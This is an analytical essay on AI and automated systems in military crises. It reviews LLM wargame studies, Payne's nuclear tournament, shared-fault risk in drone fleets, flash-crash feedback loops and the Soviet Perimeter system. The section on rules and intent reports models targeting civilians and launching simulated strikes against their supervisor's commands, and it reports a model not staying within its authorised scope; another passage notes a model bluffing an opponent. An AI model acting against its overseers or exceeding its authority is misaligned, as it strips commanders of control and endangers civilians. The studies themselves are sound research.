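Two 2024 studies of models that are now old started much of the current debate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model play all eight nations in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and scored every action for how escalatory it was. All five escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training on human feedback.

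That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. People and models agreed on about half of the actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. Changing the players' described backgrounds and preferences didn't make the models behave as such people would.

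### What a short instruction can change

If a model's advice depends on its instructions, better instructions might fix bad advice. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by rerunning the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They chose it as a hard case because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. They used only the neutral starting scenario, in which no invasion or cyberattack had occurred, and ran each version ten times.

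| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation, by contrast, lowered the score by only 8%. Having the model write out its reasoning about de-escalation before acting seems to have mattered more than giving it the relevant facts.

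The nations took about six nuclear actions across all ten games with the original instructions, and none with the instruction on de-escalation. Ten games are too few to rule out a rare nuclear strike. Escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version, and the average escalation score on the last day was 11.1 with the original instructions and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results do show that some alarming behaviour comes from careless set-up. But the game measured only whether models avoided war, not whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model could help a commander who wants to defend a claim without starting a war. Elbaum and Panter themselves note that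 escalation is sometimes the right choice.

If a short instruction can cut escalation by more than half, a different one might raise it, and an officer in a hurry may accidentally write such an instruction. Lowering the model's temperature doesn't remove this problem, because it only makes the model more likely to give the same answer to an identical question. The answer could still be wrong, or change when someone describes the situation differently.

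### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known recent experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

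On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see and grouped the results by these numbers.

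| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling by both sides | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, or any option ranked higher | 95% of games |
| Tactical nuclear use | A nuclear strike on a military target, or any option ranked higher | 95% of games |
| Strategic nuclear threat | Threatening to destroy major cities, or any option ranked higher | 76% of games |
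| Strategic nuclear war | An attack on the capital and population centres | Three times |
| Concession | Any of eight options, from a symbolic gesture to surrender | Never |

The two 95% figures refer to very different acts. King's College London put the milder one, signalling, in the headline of *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), while other coverage reported that models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In the second figure, a game could count as "tactical use" without anyone firing a nuclear weapon, because two of the options ranked above a tactical strike are threats against cities or final warnings.

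The percentages also count games, not decisions, and one choice by either side is enough. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two players made 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

This helps explain why the results differ so much from those of Jensen and colleagues, who also tested GPT-5.2 and found that every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. But it can't explain the whole difference. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, Payne's data show that the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or a higher-ranked option in up to 11% of its actions.

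The rules of the game probably account for some of the rest. On each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned little territory until someone had crossed the threshold for tactical use. The models didn't see these formulas, but they saw the territorial balance and the results of earlier turns, from which they could have learned that escalating was a way to win.

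Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both players were told that the side which struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in this scenario. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because Payne had added random accidents, which could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps but never lower it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. The LessWrong post counts 46 such accidents and objects that the published totals include them.

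### Restraint that didn't last

The experiment is more useful as evidence about predictability. Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and in the other nine the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but it won six out of eight when there was one. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between the levels for a threat against cities and a final warning.

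In one game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, near the deadline, it chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's record. A navy that tested a model only in calm conditions could also wrongly expect it to stay restrained. The patrol boat's rule was often wrong, but anyone who had watched the boat on earlier nights could have predicted its response.

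Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Those games included threats to the regime's survival and fears of a first strike, which might make any player more aggressive. A cleaner test would be to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

The choice of model also mattered. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. An armed force that replaced one model with another could therefore behave differently in a crisis even if its orders stayed the same.

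Payne also reports that Claude was deceptive. When it chose actions in the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. But players in the game chose a public signal and a private action separately, which more or less encourages bluffing, and Claude was deceiving an enemy, so the result is not evidence that it would mislead its own commander.

### What a simulated crisis can show

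*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict what a president would do. It matters less to a navy choosing a model as an adviser, because the navy needs to know how the model behaves.

Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation, which they present as plausible rather than proven. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts. This could explain why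 no model ever made a concession in Payne's games, but so could the rules of those games, under which conceding meant losing territory.

The lack of real stakes is harder to assess. Nobody dies in a human wargame either, but human players bring their careers, their training and some fear of real war. A model that treats the exercise as a game might be more careful, or less, if it had reason to think the crisis was real. In real use, a staff officer would also ask the model for options and argue with its answers, rather than leave it to act alone for 20 turns. Jensen and colleagues therefore want separate tests of each complete system, including its instructions, documents and tools.

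The studies can't be combined to show a trend either. Developers replace models within months, and each study used a different game, so differences between their results may come from the model, the rules or the wording. Among these simulations, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues put people and models through the same crisis, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Tests of rules and intent

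Models can depart from orders in ways other than escalation, and newer tests check more directly whether they respect the rules that bind armed forces. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the American military's ethics regulation. It measured how often the models answered correctly and how often they refused to answer, and reported "critical gaps".

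A model that has learned a rule can still break it when managing a conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, which breaks the legal principle of distinction between civilian and military targets. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Drinkall argues that with a gap this wide, choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

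Direct disobedience would be more serious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI in September 2026 shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These were not military tests, and they don't show how the model would treat rules of engagement.

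None of this settles whether a model can follow a commander's intent. *MA-Bench* (2026), a new test of military planning, notes that most research has looked at how models behave rather than how competent they are. A model might never escalate or break a rule and still be useless to a commander because it lets every intruder through. Hepworth and colleagues point out that with human subordinates, the commander has to make sure everyone understands the problem, which usually takes some two-way conversation.

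An armed force could test this with the patrol boat's order. It could describe the fishing boat, the drifting ship, the coast guard vessel and the attacker to a model in several wordings, ask about each a hundred times, and give the same cases to naval officers. The commander who wrote the order would mark all the answers without knowing which came from the model. The force would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

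## How one wrong response can grow into a catastrophe

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, no other ship repeated the mistake, and Iran did not respond by widening the war. A wrong response can do far more harm if identical systems repeat it, if the opponent's systems react to it automatically, if nobody can recall the weapons, or if the opponent's government mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack.

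No known war began in any of these ways. The war with Iran in 2026 started with a deliberate attack, and people called off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship that spring. The evidence that a war could begin in these ways comes from accidents that stayed small, a stock market crash and wargames.

### One fault in 200 systems

Imagine that a navy has 200 identical uncrewed boats at sea when a software update makes them mistake a common fishing radar for a missile radar. Each boat meets a vessel with this radar once every ten minutes, at staggered times, and fires on it. If people need 30 minutes to stop the boats, each boat attacks three vessels and the fleet makes 600 wrong engagements. If people need only two minutes, a fifth of the boats will have met a vessel by then, and the total is 40. In general,

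wrong engagements = *n* × *r* × *t*

where *n* is the number of systems, *r* is the number of triggering contacts each one meets per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes people need to stop them. Ammunition sets an upper limit. If each boat carried two missiles and used one per vessel, the fleet could make at most 400 wrong engagements, however slowly people reacted.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This harm depends on the system's warhead, range, ammunition and speed of attack, and on how long the correction takes. For a fleet, Scharre adds up the damage potential of every system of the same type in operation, because they probably share any software flaw.

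He illustrates the idea with four weapons that attack radars, two existing and two hypothetical. All four could use the same seeker and targeting software. The table shows what would happen if that software began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | How it reaches a target | Likely damage before someone stops it |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | An operator fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
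| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | One wrong target, anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and sends each target to a person | One wrong strike, if the person then stops approving |
| Drone that attacks by itself (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and can attack several radars | Wrong strikes until its missiles run out |

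All four weapons would have the same error rate in a laboratory test of the seeker, so an armed force that compared them only on accuracy would miss most of the difference in risk.

Scharre also argues that human variety protects an armed force, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. This matters even if people and machines err equally often. If each of 200 crews has an independent 1% chance of firing wrongly each day, the navy can expect an average of two wrong shots a day, and a day with ten or more less than once in 60 years. If 200 identical machines share a fault that appears on 1% of days and makes each of them fire once, the average is also two a day, but the machines would typically do nothing wrong for months and then all fire on the same day. No navy would accept error rates this high, but the pattern is the same at lower rates.

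The calculation makes people look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same system, and the planners who prepared to board the Chinese ship had all read the same false report. Differences between people protect an armed force much less when everyone has the same training or the same wrong information.

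Shared software faults can also be hard to foresee. According to Scharre, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Everybody knew about the date line, but testers had not found out what the software would do there.

Scharre draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such failures "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict, and in which one failure leads to the next before anyone can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, so 30 minutes to stop a fleet of boats may be optimistic.

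The reactor is an imperfect comparison. Its core still produced heat after the chain reaction stopped, so the operators had to understand the problem to fix it. A navy could switch its boats off and look for the cause later, provided it still had contact with them. But switching off 200 boats in a battle might leave the ships they protect open to attack, so commanders would want to be sure the fault was real.

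Testing beforehand can reduce the risk, but a low error rate may be misleading. A system that fires wrongly in one out of 10,000 encounters with friendly forces would do so about 200 times in two million encounters. Scharre applies this reasoning to Patriot's record in Iraq.

He thinks people kept Patriot's errors from multiplying, even though they had failed to prevent the shootdowns. Once commanders saw the system making errors, they could restrict it. A fully automatic version might have repeatedly met the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss. This seems plausible, but human correction can be imperfect too, since the second aircraft was lost after commanders had put the launchers on standby.

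### When two automatic responses meet

A fleet can also behave as its owner intended and still end up in a battle because of how the other side's fleet is programmed to respond. Two rival navies might send uncrewed boats to the same strait. One navy's boats switch on their targeting radar as a precaution when an unknown vessel comes close. The other navy's boats treat targeting radar as the start of an attack and fire, and the first navy's boats return fire. Each rule looks defensive to the people who wrote it, and testing either fleet alone would not reveal the problem.

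The size of the responses also matters. If one side answers every attack with *a* times the force it received, and the other answers with *b* times, each full exchange multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The fighting grows if the product is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1.

Suppose a restrained first navy answers each attack with 0.9 times the force it received, while the second answers with 1.3 times. Each exchange then multiplies the force by 1.17, so after ten exchanges the attacks are almost five times as large. If the first navy lowered its factor to 0.7, the multiplier would be 0.91 and the attacks would shrink. But to choose a low enough factor, it would have to know the other side's, and rivals have good reasons to keep their software secret. If people made each decision, they could see that the attacks were growing and change their response, whereas fixed rules would continue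 to apply until something outside them intervened.

The best-known real example comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

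The market was already nervous about a debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

Other firms' high-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster even though there were few new buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program finished the sale in about 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours.

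The selling program followed its instructions. Its designers had used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, which works well on most days. That measure failed when other programs produced volume by passing the same contracts back and forth.

The official explanation of the crash is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official at the commodity regulator said he was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre notes that independent research suggests several causes, but he finds that the analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse. That is enough for the comparison with weapons, although it doesn't establish that automated trading started the crash.

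Financial markets have safeguards against a flash crash that war lacks. During the flash crash, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price stopped falling and began to recover. Exchanges could also cancel many of the most absurd trades afterwards. Regulators later extended the use of "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. Two navies have no exchange above them that can pause a battle, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre concludes that armed forces would have to build their own safeguards.

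Other differences make escalation easier to stop in war than in a market. A trading program can react in thousandths of a second and trade all day, while a missile takes minutes to arrive and a boat soon runs out of them. These limits give people some chance to step in. The comparison is closest in cyber operations, where attack and defence are both software and no weapon has to travel.

Uncrewed systems are likely to meet more often at sea. Breaking Defense (2024) describes American and Chinese plans to fill the Pacific with uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. It also reports that, after a tabletop wargame with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, CNAS urged Washington to lead in writing rules to help such craft avoid collisions.

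### Weapons that miss the ceasefire

Governments sometimes manage to stop a fight that neither side wants, but weapons they have already launched may keep attacking. A Harpy drone launched five minutes before a noon ceasefire could still dive into a radar at almost 2:30 p.m., and its operators may have no way to recall it. The larger drone that Scharre imagines could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles. Radio barely works underwater, so a vessel there might be out of contact for much longer.

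The harm a wrong response can cause depends largely on what the designers programmed the system to do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force to protect itself. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may attack new targets that it finds on its own.

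None of these fully solves the problem of the ceasefire, because the terms describe how much the vehicle may do without further orders, while a ceasefire changes whether it should be fighting at all. Even the fail-safe vehicle would attack a target that someone approved at eleven o'clock, because the approval was valid when the vehicle lost contact. The fail-dangerous vehicle might shoot at a patrol sent to escort it home.

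A system that ignores its operators can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a system to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys its owner. Nobody would want to go near an armed drone in that state, so it could close a stretch of sea much as a minefield does. During a ceasefire, it might keep out ships coming to exchange prisoners or clear wreckage.

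People also fight on after losing contact. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan surrendered, and dismissed leaflets announcing the peace as an enemy trick. He is famous because he was unusual; most soldiers eventually noticed that the war had stopped. A drone without a radio link, however, will detect only what its designers programmed it to look for.

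The government that owned the lost drones could warn its opponent about them. This might save lives, but it would reveal where the drones were and what they could do. The opponent would also have to believe the warning. If a drone then sank a ship, its government would claim that it had wanted peace but couldn't reach its own weapon, and a government that wanted one last attack would claim the same thing.

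### A missile that nobody ordered

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. Pakistan's military described the intrusion publicly the next day and demanded an explanation. On 11 March India's defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian air force blamed the launch on three officers' departures from standard procedure and dismissed them.

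For about two days, Pakistan had no official explanation for a missile from a rival that also has nuclear weapons, but it did not attack. This is evidence that governments can show restraint when they don't know whether anyone ordered an act. It is better evidence than a wargame provides, because both countries had a lot to lose.

Several circumstances made restraint easier. Only one missile had arrived, and it had done little damage. The two countries were not in an acute crisis, and nothing else suggested that India was starting a war. Pakistan also had time to decide, because the missile had already landed and no second one was on its way. If the missile had hit a barracks during a border clash, Pakistan's leaders would have been just as unsure of India's intentions but under much more pressure to act.

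A fault in an automated system might not leave such reassuring evidence. A lone missile looks like an accident partly because few governments would start a war with one unarmed missile. Forty attacks in two minutes, from boats spread across a strait, would look planned. The people under attack might know that identical software can fail everywhere at once, but they would risk their own fleet by acting on that explanation. A fault shared by many boats therefore does more damage than a fault in one, and is also harder to accept as an accident.

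A quick apology would help, but perhaps not enough. Scharre considers the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when Soviet leaders could have called Washington on the hotline to ask whether it had launched missiles. The answer would have been almost worthless, since the United States would have denied a real attack too. India's story was easier to believe because no further missiles came, and India could name a cause and punish the people it held responsible. If a machine fired wrongly because of its training, engineers might need weeks to find the cause, and there might be no obvious officer to dismiss.

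### RAND's game with thinking machines

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study that included a wargame with human players. The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

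According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, the United States opened the game with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. American and Japanese ships then exercised around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. This bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it.

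After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China answered with a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. When play stopped, the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

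RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. Players also chose different autonomous settings for their systems to show resolve. Wong recalls that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she says the game was different after people died.

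RAND also compared combinations of people and machines. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely where people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, as on the American and Japanese side, and very likely where machines make the decisions and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. However, the safer arrangement left the initiative with China.

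The account of the moves supports the concern about unclear signals better than the concern about speed. The single-ship blockade puzzled the Americans because they could not work out what an AI-directed move was meant to signal. But the submarine sank because the allies decided to sink it after losing several machines, not because two algorithms reacted to each other in milliseconds. The missile attack was retaliation for the deaths. Machines may have pushed the players into a confusing situation, but people played a large part in what followed, according to the account.

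This was also a single game about imaginary systems. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or offered talks after the first aircraft was lost. There was no comparison game without AI, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation AI caused.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used crisis games to compare how players responded to a rival great power with different levels of AI adoption. The games were run in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The level of adoption had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they generally tried to combine several instruments of power in every case. This is some evidence against the idea that AI by itself makes leaders reckless. It is less relevant to shared faults or lost contact, because the games tested how people respond to what they believe about a rival's AI,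 not how deployed weapons behave.

Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that when deterrence fails, a single technology is usually an enabler rather than the main cause. It found the greatest risk where several technologies combine to aggravate older causes of conflict. That fits the wargame, in which the players had a dispute over who would dominate the region before any machine acted.

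### When the loss is only a machine

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which proposes a logic of "remote-controlled restraint". A government that loses a drone loses no crew, so it feels less anger and less public pressure to retaliate.

To test this, he put national security professionals into crisis scenarios that differed in whether the aircraft shot down was a drone or had people on board. He then checked the results with a survey experiment. This design let him attribute a difference in the response to the type of aircraft, which was not possible with RAND's single game. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose retaliation.

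On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war. President Trump said he had called off air strikes because an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. This supports Lin-Greenberg's explanation, but it also means the United States came close to killing people in response.

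RAND's game is a partial counterexample, because the allies sank a crewed submarine after China had shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The difference may be that Lin-Greenberg's teams faced the loss of one aircraft, whereas RAND's players had also seen a blockade and a sunken cargo ship. A government that would easily tolerate losing one drone may see repeated losses as a campaign.

Lin-Greenberg's result also concerns the loss of a machine, but much of the danger of automatic response comes from what a machine might hit. If an uncrewed patrol boat sinks another uncrewed boat, both governments may be glad that nobody was on board. If it sinks a fishing boat or a coast guard ship, the victims are people, and their government has all the reasons for anger that he found after the loss of a crewed aircraft. It might be even angrier if it learned that no person had decided to fire. Replacing crews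 with machines therefore reduces escalation most when both sides do it and no civilians are nearby.

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more common but less likely to grow. Leaders are more willing to use them because no crew is at risk.

Whether drones make a wider war more or less likely depends on how much they reduce the risk per incident and how many more incidents they cause. If crewed aircraft cause five incidents a year between two rivals, and each has a 2% chance of leading to a wider war, the rivals can expect 0.1 wars a year, or one a decade. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.4%, the expected number falls to 0.08 a year with 20 incidents but rises to 0.12 with 30. With one-fifth of the risk per incident, drones make the rivals safer only if they cause fewer than five times as many incidents.

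## Automatic response as a deliberate threat

Armed forces usually accept a fixed response so that they can act quickly. A government may also want the response to be fixed, because rivals who know that nobody can call it off have a strong reason not to trigger it. This is the best argument for inflexibility, and it comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

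A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. Charles de Gaulle, as French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris" to defend an ally.

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested ways around this problem, which Schwartz and Horowitz summarise in *Out of the Loop* (2025). In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But a climber who steps closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

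An automatic weapon could deter a rival in either way. If it works like the missing steering wheel, the threat depends on the machine firing when the rival crosses the line and at no other time, so a false alarm does only harm. If it works like the climber at the edge, the risk of a false alarm is part of what frightens the rival.

In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it and can still steer. If both drivers do it at once, they crash. The threat also works only on people who can choose how to respond. If a navy announced that its frigates fire automatically on aircraft within 30 kilometres, this might keep patrol planes away better than a captain who could hesitate, but it wouldn't protect an airliner whose pilot was lost.

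### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, went into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Most of what is public comes from former insiders, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most accounts describe roughly this sequence:

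1. Soviet leaders switched the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors that measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked its link to the General Staff, the military high command. If the link worked and no further signs of attack followed for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it assumed that someone in charge was alive and shut down, according to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*.
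4. If the link was dead, the system gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
5. The people in the bunker could then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and order the remaining nuclear missiles to fire.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to people. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, mentions three officers in the bunker, while other accounts describe one. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, called them the "so-called human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

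It is unclear how much of a safeguard the soldiers in the bunker were. They would have had a machine's report of an explosion, a dead line to Moscow and a checklist, and soldiers are trained to follow checklists. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, described the system to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). When Thompson asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

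Perimeter was also a poor example of Schelling's steering wheel, because the Soviet government didn't tell its rival about it. According to IEEE Spectrum, it became an open secret only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because it, too, has been kept secret.

According to Yarynich and a second source whom Thompson interviewed, Perimeter's makers mainly wanted to restrain their own side. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the explanation that the system would "cool down all these hotheads". A leader who feared that an American strike would destroy the Soviet command might launch on the first uncertain warning. With Perimeter switched on, that leader could wait to see whether anything exploded, since retaliation no longer depended on anyone in Moscow surviving. A false satellite warning like the one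 Petrov doubted would not have been enough to start the sequence.

This is a better argument for automation than the one about threats, but it applies only to a system that waits for both an explosion and a loss of contact, and leaves the last step to a person. Russia appears to have kept the system. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* cites a Russian commander who said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander who said in 2018 that it had "even been improved".

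### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States might need an automatic system of its own because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes to respond. Stealthy cruise missiles might go unnoticed until they had destroyed parts of the command system.

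Under the proposal, the president would choose responses to various attacks in advance. AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and send the orders. It would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so it might launch before anything had exploded. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders time to wait because it required explosions before launching, and the proposal has no such requirement.

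Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI's "failures are numerous" and listed three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could put its rivals under the same time pressure by placing missiles near their borders, in the hope that they would negotiate.

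Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied a month later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), where he argued that Russia's new weapons had not changed much. Its Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more warning. Its Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach the American nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but an old one, since the Soviet Union could have used them too. The age of the danger doesn't show that it is tolerable.

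O'Brien's other, stronger objection is that an automatic system would have to act on unreliable information. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but in Go the position of every stone is certain. In a war, the enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some of them, and the system would have to interpret the gaps. O'Brien preferred more conventional solutions, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if the government is gone. Such a letter also fixes the response in advance, but a person opens it and can look for signs that the war really happened.

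Michael Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, added that engineers would have to train the warning software entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

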